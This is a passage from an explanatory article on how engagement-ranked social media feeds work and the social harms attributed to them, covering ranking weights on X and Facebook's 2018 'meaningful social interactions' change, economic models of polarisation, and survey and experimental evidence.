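# Unintended social harms from products optimised for engagement

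## How products come to be optimised for engagement, and what "unintended" means

Engagement optimisation means choosing content or design features by how much they raise engagement, or by how much a model predicts they will. Engagement here means recorded user behaviour: clicks, likes, comments, shares, viewing time and return visits. Social media companies adopted the practice on a large scale in the 2010s to order their news feeds, and it has since spread to video apps and, more recently, chatbots. Critics blame these products for broad social harms, including political hostility, poor mental health in teenagers and violence against minorities. The makers did not set out to cause these harms. The dispute is over whether the products contributed to them, through which design choices, and how much the makers knew.

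### How a ranked feed works

Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) use ranking algorithms, which score candidate posts and decide which ones each user sees and in what order. Early feeds mostly showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. This worked less well as people followed more accounts. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) cites Instagram's figure that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Instagram and Twitter switched to ranked feeds that year.

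The large platforms all choose and rank posts in much the same way. The system first gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and, increasingly, posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it, sharing it or watching it to the end. It bases these estimates largely on how similar users responded to similar posts. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which sets how much that action counts, and adds up the results to give the post a score. Finally, it sorts the posts by score, thins out repeated posts by the same author, inserts advertisements and shows the top of the list.

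The scoring step is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁ × P₁(u, i) + w₂ × P₂(u, i) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(u, i)

Here u is the user and i is the item. P₁ is the predicted probability that the user takes action 1 on that item, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight on that action. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It describes this sum as the typical core of a ranking system, to which companies often add hundreds more terms and adjustments.

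X (2026) gives the same formula in the public description of its For You feed, with negative weights on actions such as blocking, muting and reporting. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code X released in August 2026, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The table applies these weights to two posts, using invented probabilities.

| Action | Weight | Post A: chance | Post A: points | Post B: chance | Post B: points |
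|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Score | | | 0.077 | | 0.173 |

Post B scores much higher because the user is more likely to reply to it, even though they are less likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. If the predicted chance of a report rose to 0.1%, Post B's score would fall below zero. The weights apply to the predicted chances that one viewer will take each action, not to counts of what other people have already done, so JOPR rejects the popular interpretation that one report on X cancels 468 likes.

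A model trained on data produces the probabilities, while people at the company choose and revise the weights. Mick's running commentary on the code, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, records that X changed the weight on a "not interested" tap from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. This matters for responsibility because somebody decides that a reply is worth ten times as much as a like, even though no engineer decides that a given user should see a given post.

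### Why companies rank by engagement

Most social media companies earn most of their money by selling their users' attention to advertisers. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lists both its "ability to retain or increase users and engagement levels" and its reliance on advertising revenue among the risks to its results. How a company charges advertisers also affects the kind of engagement it seeks. Edelson and co-authors, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, note that YouTube and TikTok typically charge per view, which makes long sessions valuable, while Facebook and X more often charge for an action such as a click, so they gain more from interaction. The sums involved are large enough to justify extensive tuning. Meta (2025) told investors that its recommendation systems had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads by 10% in a single quarter.

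Ranking also increases retention, the industry's term for users coming back. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in a 2018 experiment, their time on the site was down by 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these results, caution that the ranked feeds use many factors besides predicted engagement, so the differences reflect the whole ranking system rather than predicted engagement alone.

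Companies also optimise for engagement because data on it is plentiful. A company may want contented users, steady long-term income and perhaps a better-informed public, but it cannot use those goals directly to choose which video to show next. It can use engagement, because it can record a user's reaction to every item they scroll past. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views rather than thumbs-up ratings and surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on completed views.

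### What product tests catch and what they miss

Companies decide on most changes to these systems by A/B testing. They give a new version to a randomly chosen group of users, leave a second group on the old version, and compare the two groups on a set of metrics. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would normally produce is an effect of the change. Drug trials use the same logic, and the method works very well for the questions it can answer.

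The limits of product testing come from how companies use it. Cunningham and colleagues report that tests to decide on a launch typically last one to two weeks and use metrics such as clicks, posts viewed and quality scores. Teams may also compare users in general with a "holdback", a group that received none of the new features, over six to twelve months. Massachi (2022), in *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose*, likens a company's headline metrics to gravity, because staff whose rewards depend on engagement keep returning to it and may undo a colleague's safety measure without noticing. In early 2021, for example, Facebook trained a model to recognise posts that surveyed users called "bad for the world". Demoting those posts worked, but people also opened the app less often, and, as Narayanan recounts, Facebook put a weaker version into use.

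A two-week test can mislead even a company that cares only about usage, because some effects take longer to appear. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. The company also removed several quality filters for a random group of users, who viewed about 0.4% more posts after one month but were less active than everyone else after two years. At YouTube, demoting tabloid-style videos had cut watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

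Other effects reach people who did not receive the change being tested. If a change to the feed leads politicians to post more insults, or newsrooms to write angrier headlines, users in the comparison group see these too, as do people with no account, so the test detects no difference between the two groups. Statisticians call the general problem interference. Publishers report adapting to ranking changes in ways that experiments on individual users cannot detect.

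A test also can't detect effects that nobody measured, and it can miss those measured on too few people. Suppose a company launches ten changes in a year and each adds 1% to time spent. The gains compound, so by the end of the year users spend about 10.5% more time on the product (1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.105). Suppose each change also lowers users' wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread used to compare effects, with 0.2 SD conventionally considered small. The company logs time spent for every user, so a test with millions of people will detect the 1% increase, but it has to measure wellbeing by questionnaire. If 10,000 people in each group reply, the two averages will typically differ by about 0.014 SD through chance alone. That is larger than the harm itself, and the test has roughly a one in ten chance of detecting the harm. To detect it four times out of five at the usual threshold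 for significance, the company would need about 157,000 replies in each group.

So all ten changes will probably launch, and if the harms simply add up, wellbeing will drop by 0.1 SD. A survey would clearly detect a drop of that size if it compared 10,000 replies from users who got the changes with 10,000 from a holdback group that got none of them.

So far, even large changes to ranking have usually moved broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD), according to Cunningham and colleagues. They cite a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people, which found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had received recent ranking changes and users from whom the changes had been withheld for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, a survey this large would usually detect an effect of about 0.02 SD, so the result is fairly strong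 evidence that the changes had no large average effect on the people who received them. The comparison could still miss harm that affected both groups equally or was concentrated among a few users.

### When the proxy and the goal come apart

In its popular form, Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. A measure used to rank a feed can fail like this in two ways.

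The first is selection. Engagement and quality may go together across most posts but diverge among the few with the highest scores, which are the ones people see. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that items with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. Massachi argues from Zuckerberg's remark that every type of harmful material will tend to rise to the top of a feed ranked by engagement. However, the curve in Massachi's slides is a sketch, and Massachi urges platforms to publish the measured one.

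The second is that the people who make the posts adapt. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly reposted copied material that had already drawn high engagement. X has had the same problem with replies. Its ranking gives a post so many points for a likely reply that people have an incentive to write posts that solicit replies. In November 2026, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says predicted replies to a labelled post do not count towards its rank, although Mick could not confirm from the public code that the last switch for this was on.

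Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that people watch what they like and then give more respectable answers in surveys. Economists use "revealed preference" for what people's behaviour suggests they want, and "stated preference" for what they say they want when asked. There is a real case for trusting revealed preferences more, because acting on a preference takes time, while stating one takes little effort.

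What people do is weaker evidence of what they want when they use a feed than when they buy, say, a car. A swipe takes a fraction of a second and very little thought. Narayanan gives the example of a user who lingers on an angry video and regrets it later. Behaviour also depends on how the company sets up the choice. An internal Meta document from 2021, which came out in a lawsuit by the state of Massachusetts, recorded that 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to switch the feature on themselves. When hiding was the default, 35% left it on. It is hard to treat either figure as the share of users who prefer hidden like counts.

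Several studies have examined whether engagement-driven feeds match what users value or prefer. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes research on 715 X users who filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in that user's For You feed than posts that matched them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 people in which users set weights on the values they wanted to see. The resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones.

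These results make it hard to argue that engagement directly measures what people want, but they do not show that survey answers do. Someone who values tolerance may still want to read an intolerant post and argue with it. Survey answers also depend on wording. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that users often respond quite differently when asked whether a post angers them personally than when asked whether it would anger others. In the Twitter study, ranking by stated preference reduced angry and hostile content but may have strengthened echo chambers.

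A feed that gave every user exactly what they would want on reflection could still harm other people. An externality is a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the choice that produced it, such as smoke from a factory. A user who enjoys a false story about an election, and would say so in any survey, bears almost none of the harm it does to the election. Measuring user satisfaction more accurately would not reduce this kind of harm, and might increase it.

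### Three senses of "unintended"

The subject starts with *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 essay in which the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate action so often has results nobody expected. Ignorance and error account for many cases. Merton added the "imperious immediacy of interest", by which he meant wanting the immediate result so much that one does not consider the others. This fairly describes a product team with a launch target and a two-week test. Merton also warned against assuming that an unforeseen result must be bad.

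Merton's word was "unanticipated", which is narrower than "unintended". Edelson and co-authors describe how deaths per mile on American roads rose in the early 1960s, partly because cars were heavier and it was fashionable to use chrome instead of fabric in the interiors. They write that nobody set out to harm consumers, and that the harm came from many small choices made to sell cars. But this could be true of a manufacturer whether it knew nothing of the danger, had guessed at it, or already had the injury reports on file.

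In the first situation, the company does not foresee the harm. Whether it is to blame then depends on whether it should have looked for the harm, given what it knew about its product and how much checking would have cost.

In the second sense of "unintended", the company foresees the harm but does not aim at it. For example, a team might add late-night notifications to raise return visits, expecting that some users will lose sleep. The team does not want anyone to be tired, but it has accepted that some users will be, and it has to justify that to them.

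In the third sense, the company launches in good faith, discovers the harm later and leaves the design in place. When it discovered the harm and what it would have had to give up to fix it both matter a great deal. Facebook's weaker "bad for the world" model is close to this sense, since the company knew of a stronger remedy and gave up part of it to protect usage.

Criminal law draws comparable lines. The American Model Penal Code separates acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently, and people who lacked purpose can still be culpable under the other three. A product can move from the first sense to the third without any change to its code, when a researcher inside the company presents a finding. Whether this means the company knows is open to dispute, because one team seeing a slide is very different from the chief executive making a decision. Companies also have a perverse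 incentive not to study their products' effects, because they can then go on calling those effects unforeseen. In 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which major platform companies had examined the effects of their own algorithms.

Blaming a design to any degree assumes that it made something worse than it would have been under some alternative. The obvious alternative is a newest-first feed, but that is also an algorithm that favours some posts over others, and it does not always contain less abuse. The Twitter users on the chronological feed had a rate of "marginally abusive" posts about 8% higher than users of the ranked feed. Because the ranked feed also included quality filters, that figure cannot show the effect of ranking by engagement alone. Other possible baselines include the same ranking with a lower weight on replies, a feed built on survey answers, or no product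 at all, and a design that is worse than one of these may not be worse than another.

Averages can also hide harm. A 1% average change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them and none for the rest, and a run of diet videos that most people ignore may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Any claim that a product increased harm therefore needs to specify which users were affected and what alternative design the product is being compared with.

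## Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that led friends and relatives to interact over posts that people only read or watched. The company called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The case is unusually well documented because in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed many internal documents, which the Wall Street Journal reported as the Facebook Files. The documents include the points Facebook gave to each kind of response, staff warnings about the results, and the remedies that managers accepted or rejected.

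### The stated aim and the business problem

Mark Zuckerberg said he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for wellbeing than contact with other people. He presented the change as a sacrifice, predicting that people would spend less time on Facebook.

The company talked less about its other reason for the change, which was a decline in user activity. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared users might eventually leave. Facebook's teams never established why the numbers had fallen, but they suspected that video and other professional content was partly responsible.

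Facebook's stated motive could be sincere even though it also had a commercial one. In an internal training video, an employee said Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. On that view, looking after users also served the business. The two aims conflicted later, when staff proposed fixes that might reduce engagement.

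### The new points

Facebook built the first version in just over a month. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 that explains how. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some people's posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts those people would write. So the weights partly reflected what kept people posting, which may differ from what they found meaningful. Many of the people surveyed, for example, placed little value on having their posts reshared.

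A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed already took account of likes, comments and shares. She said the company had done significant research and run three tests before the launch.

For the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. A significant comment needed at least five different words or similar units of text. For replies to event invitations, Metz reports 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 5 for an ordinary reply and 30 for a significant one.

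The table applies these points to a friend's holiday photo and an angry political post that another friend shared. The response counts are invented, and both posts have the same number of viewers.

| Response | Points each | Photo: responses | Photo: points | Political post: responses | Political post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 120 | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
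| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 15 | 450 |
| Total | | 132 | 230 | 75 | 630 |

The photo would rank first, by 132 to 75, if every response counted equally, but under the new points the political post ranks first, by 630 to 230. Most of the difference comes from the political post's 15 long comments, which earn the same points whether the commenters are congratulating or insulting each other.

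These totals assume that all the responses came from friends of the poster. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the responder and the poster only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. If all the responses to the political post had come from strangers, its score would drop to 189 and the photo would rank first again.

Reshares offered a way around this discount. When someone reshared a politician's post, their friends argued about it underneath, and those comments counted as contact between friends. Facebook's ranking included a prediction, called "downstream MSI", of the interactions a post would collect as people passed it on. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, quotes an internal document that describes this as the main way MSI worked on public content. A reshare that started a discussion among a reader's friends helped a newspaper or politician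 much more than a like, which was worth little.

By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and, for the most part, increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz describes a 2019 research note that recorded a rise in the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. But in repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

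### How publishers and parties adapted

A change in ranking weights first alters which posts people see. Over the following months it can also alter what publishers and politicians post, because they track how their posts perform. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. He said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

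BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. But in November 2018 a Facebook researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed, based on a check of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments led to more clicks, since a shocking story might attract both. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns. But the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, against 12% for ABC News, so the new ranking did not simply favour partisan outlets.

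In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote up what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

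These are the parties' own estimates, and a party whose posts have turned nasty has a reason to blame an algorithm. Neither published account of the note includes a count of posts before and after the change, which would be a much better test. Still, the parties' descriptions of their own conduct were unflattering, and several in different countries gave the same explanation. If they were right, Facebook's usual experiments would have missed much of the effect because of interference between the test groups.

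Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation in general, but it does not address the researchers' narrower point that parties were changing their posts to suit the ranking.

### Borderline posts and the limits of demotion

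In 2018 Zuckerberg wrote that engagement rises as content nears the limit of what is allowed, wherever Facebook draws that limit. This suggests that banning more content would not have been enough to solve the problem. If Facebook bans graphic violence, for example, milder violence becomes the most engaging material of its kind still on the site. Massachi describes similar gradations from sadness to self-harm and from exaggeration to dangerous falsehood. A stricter rule removes the worst posts, but a feed ranked by engagement will then promote whatever comes closest to breaking the new rule.

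Instead of removing some posts, Facebook demoted them by lowering their scores. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that a demotion could halve a post's score. The average post scored a few hundred, so this usually pushed it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as high as a billion, which was enough to keep them at the top of the feed even when halved.

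### The "angry" reaction and other fixes

Facebook could also have changed the points its ranking gave to different interactions. From 2017 it had counted each of its five new reaction emojis as five likes, because it assumed that choosing one showed a stronger response. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that coverage of the "angry" emoji made this sound like a decision to promote anger, when "love" and "haha" had the same weight. But a staff member had warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

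In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four likes. Staff proposed in 2019 weighting some reactions lower than others, but at the last minute the company dropped the plan to do so worldwide. In the debate over the weights, some employees pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and that posts which provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. In 2020 Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 likes, and that September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. An internal proposal from July shows that staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

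After the last cut, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and their activity did not fall. Facebook adjusted other signals at around the same time, for example by ignoring comments of a single character, so the cut may not account for the whole improvement. The angry emoji was also rare, with 429 million clicks a week against 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks would have added only about 2 billion points to the 63 billion from likes. Comments and reshares mattered more. In the worked example, the political post still scores 530 without its 100 points for reactions, well ahead of the photo.

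Facebook adopted only some of the changes its staff proposed for reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first posted. Staff then focused on downstream MSI, and early tests showed that reducing its influence on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. According to her memo of April 2020, he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

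The restriction to civic and health posts mattered most outside rich countries. It relied on Facebook's software to identify civic posts, and an internal proposal noted that the software missed many of them in countries the company considered at risk of violence or instability. The proposal therefore recommended removing downstream MSI from all content in those countries. Another Facebook employee pointed out that some of the supporting data came only from the United States.

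By spring 2020, Facebook had evidence that one part of its formula helped spread false content, but it removed that part only for some subjects and some countries. This is close to the third sense of "unintended", a harm that a company discovers and leaves in place, although Facebook left only part of this harm in place. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering for the feed, replied that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook employed an integrity team for that reason. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

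### A model of the feedback loop

Zuckerberg's observation concerns the kind of content people respond to, but a model by Germano and colleagues, three economists and computer scientists, starts from differences in who responds. In the model, giving more weight to likes and shares can spread extreme content even if most users have no taste for it and the platform isn't trying to promote it.

The people in the model want to know the truth about some question, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their initial views form a bell curve centred on the truth, and so do the positions of the available news items. Each person can see which side an item is on before opening it, and most people prefer their own side. They are also more likely to click on items near the top of the list. Having read an item, they may "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. They do this only if the item is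 close to their own view, and people with extreme views are more likely to highlight anything at all. In the simplest version of the formula, the probability that someone is an active user of this kind is:

P(active) = 1 − exp(−z² / 2)

Here z is the person's distance from the centre in standard deviations. The probability is zero at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

The platform then ranks items by popularity:

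popularity = clicks + η × highlights

η (eta) is the extra weight on a highlight, and the 2018 change corresponds to raising it. If a moderate article and an extreme one each get 100 clicks, and 10 readers highlight the first and 50 the second, they tie at 100 when η is zero, but the extreme article leads 350 to 150 when η is 5. The extreme article then moves up the list, where more of the moderate readers see and click on it, which raises its popularity further.

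Germano and colleagues show that a larger η raises engagement, misinformation and polarisation. They measure misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the items people click on, and polarisation as the gap between the average items chosen by the two sides. When they raised η from 0 to 100 in a simulation, misinformation rose from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8, on the model's own scale. Their proof makes the simplifying assumption that an item's average rank falls in a straight line as its expected popularity rises, which simulations support.

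The result also depends on extreme users being the most active. If everyone is equally likely to highlight, the same increase in η lowers misinformation to 1.7 and polarisation to 1.3, because most people's views are near the truth and their likes push good items up. In a study of over 10 million American Facebook users, Bakshy and colleagues found that shares of political news clustered at the two ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. So a heavy weight on sharing could be harmful for political news and useful for restaurant reviews.

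The main version of the model also assumes that the truth lies in the middle, so an extreme item is misleading by definition. Germano and colleagues show in an appendix that when the truth lies far to one side, a larger η can reduce misinformation. The model predicts that lowering η always reduces engagement, which fits poorly with Facebook's finding that activity held up after it stopped counting angry reactions.

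*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) supports the basic loop with an experiment on hundreds of people. The research team included two of the model's three creators. Participants chose from ranked lists of news articles, and each choice changed the ranking for later participants. When highlights earned a large bonus and each political group had its own ranking, people chose more extreme and more polarised articles than they did under a neutral ranking. The experiment changed both features at once, so it cannot separate their effects, and it measured what people clicked on rather than what they came to believe.

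### Survey evidence from Italy and the United States

Germano and colleagues compared survey answers from before and after the 2018 change to find out whether it affected political attitudes. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change over time in a group exposed to an event and subtracts the change in a less exposed group. This removes any trend that affected both groups equally, but it gives the wrong answer if something else happened to only one group at the same time.

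| | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2017 to June 2018 | Six surveys, January 2016 to July 2019 |
| Responses | 26,558 | 11,234 |
| More exposed group | People who used the internet to form political opinions | Facebook users |
| Comparison group | People who did not | Users of other social media |
| Share with non-moderate views before the change | 36% | 19% |
| Estimated increase | 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points | 4.4 to 7.3 percentage points |

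The increases are about 0.1 SD in Italy and between 0.11 and 0.19 SD in the United States. In Italy they appeared from the third month after the change, which is consistent with publishers and users needing time to adapt. Italians who relied on the internet also became more polarised in their feelings about the parties. The article's text gives this increase as 0.9 SD, but the figures in its table imply about 0.12 SD, a small effect.

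The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook. Internet use is a reasonable stand-in, since almost 80% of Italian internet users were on Facebook, but it also covers every other website. The general election in March 2018 may have affected people who followed politics online differently from those who watched it on television. Leaving out January to March and adding the rest of 2018 gives similar results, which addresses the effect of the campaign but not any later effects of the election. The polarisation measure is also a limitation, because it uses people's stated chances of voting for each party to infer how they felt about it.

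The American data identify Facebook users directly. But there were only three surveys before the change and three after, at irregular intervals, so it is hard to check whether the two groups were following the same trend beforehand. One of the four estimates is not statistically significant even at the lenient 10% level. The analysis also compares the people using Facebook at the time of each survey, so if moderates left during 2018, the remaining users would look more extreme even if nobody had changed their views.

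Together, the surveys are modest evidence that the change made some people's politics more extreme. They cannot show which weight was responsible, because Facebook introduced the points, the discounts for strangers and the reshare predictions together. They are also in tension with experiments during the 2020 American election, which altered what people saw on Facebook without detectably changing their attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that those experiments were too short and involved too few users to detect effects that spread through the whole network.

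### A tax on engagement

The remedy Germano and colleagues propose is an "engagement tax", a charge that the platform pays for every like or share. Economists have long recommended taxes of this kind for externalities such as pollution. In the model the platform maximises:

engagement − τ × highlights

The tax on each highlight is τ (tau). Without the tax, the platform gains from raising η as far as it can. A higher tax leads the platform to choose a lower η because it must pay for every extra highlight, and misinformation and polarisation fall. The tax is attractive to a government because officials can count likes and shares without judging which posts are true.

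Heavy sharing does no harm in the model when the subject is not political, so Germano and colleagues suggest that the tax could apply only to areas such as politics and health. Someone would then have to classify posts by subject, which Facebook struggled to do in many countries. They also warn that a platform might respond by personalising its rankings more, which raises polarisation in the model whatever the value of η. A tax on likes and shares would also leave clicks and viewing time untaxed, which would encourage Facebook to return to promoting the passive viewing it said in 2018 it wanted to reduce.

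## Experiments that replaced the ranking on Facebook and X

Randomised experiments avoid the main weakness of the Italian and American surveys because they change the ranking and keep everything else the same. Since 2020 researchers have run such experiments on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, X and Bluesky, a smaller network whose open design lets outsiders build their own feeds. Most measured affective polarisation, or dislike of people who support the other political side. Researchers usually measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

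Comparisons with a platform's own feed test its whole ranking system, not just its use of engagement. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said in an interview in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that probably no platform had ranked by engagement alone since 2014 or 2015.

### What the rankings show people

The Twitter study *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* gives the most detailed comparison of content. In February 2023 its researchers recruited 806 American users and asked them to install a browser extension. The extension covered the page while it copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order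 and answered the same questions about each one.

The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose expressed more anger than the newest-first tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility towards a political out-group, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest-first ones, and 46% expressed hostility towards an out-group, compared with 38%. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD). They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the newest-first political tweets, by 0.18 SD.

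The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to leave people happier and less angry, because Twitter tests its rankings by whether users come back. Readers reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The study found that tweets from the reader's political opponents made up 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 11% in the newest-first feed, while the share from the reader's own side rose only from 48% to 50%. This contradicts the popular theory that rankings polarise people by putting them in "filter bubbles", where they don't see the other side's views. If the ranking did harm, it was probably by showing people angrier political tweets.

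These differences could understate the ranking's influence, because the newest-first feed was not free of its effects. Twitter's ranking had introduced people to some of the accounts they follow, and people who write tweets may already have learned what it promotes. On the other hand, participants gave their reactions straight after each tweet, and brief irritation may not last until the next day.

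A 2026 *Nature* study on Bluesky avoided the problem of mixed rankings by using rankings the researchers wrote themselves. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned each person to an engagement ranking, a newest-first feed or a ranking designed to limit the influence of extreme users. Compared with newest-first, the engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

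People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently from the other groups. Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement ranking imitated those on larger platforms, so the exact percentages may not hold on those platforms. The direction of the effect matches the Twitter study, and the two studies together are good evidence that ranking by engagement makes a political feed angrier.

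### Turning the ranking off

It is much harder to show that an angrier feed changes what people think. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta on a set of large experiments. For one of them, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the normal ranking to a newest-first feed. Over three months, this had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge.

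The content of people's feeds changed a great deal. On both platforms people saw more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less abuse, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Some of these changes might be expected to calm people and others to stir them up, so their effects may have cancelled out. The experiment is strong evidence that newest-first feeds do not quickly reduce polarisation, but weaker evidence about rankings that remove abuse without adding unreliable news.

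Other experiments changed one feature at a time. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. Participants saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but eight measures of their attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, did not measurably change. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the experiments that cut reshares or removed political advertisements also left political attitudes unchanged.

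The reshare result is some evidence against the view that Facebook's 2018 formula polarised people mainly by carrying political arguments from friend to friend. One possible explanation is that most people see little politics on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues found that political information and news made up only a small fraction of what American users saw from like-minded sources, so even a large change to the ranking may alter only a few political posts a day. The experiments that did shift attitudes were mostly on X, which has much more political content.

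### Turning the ranking on

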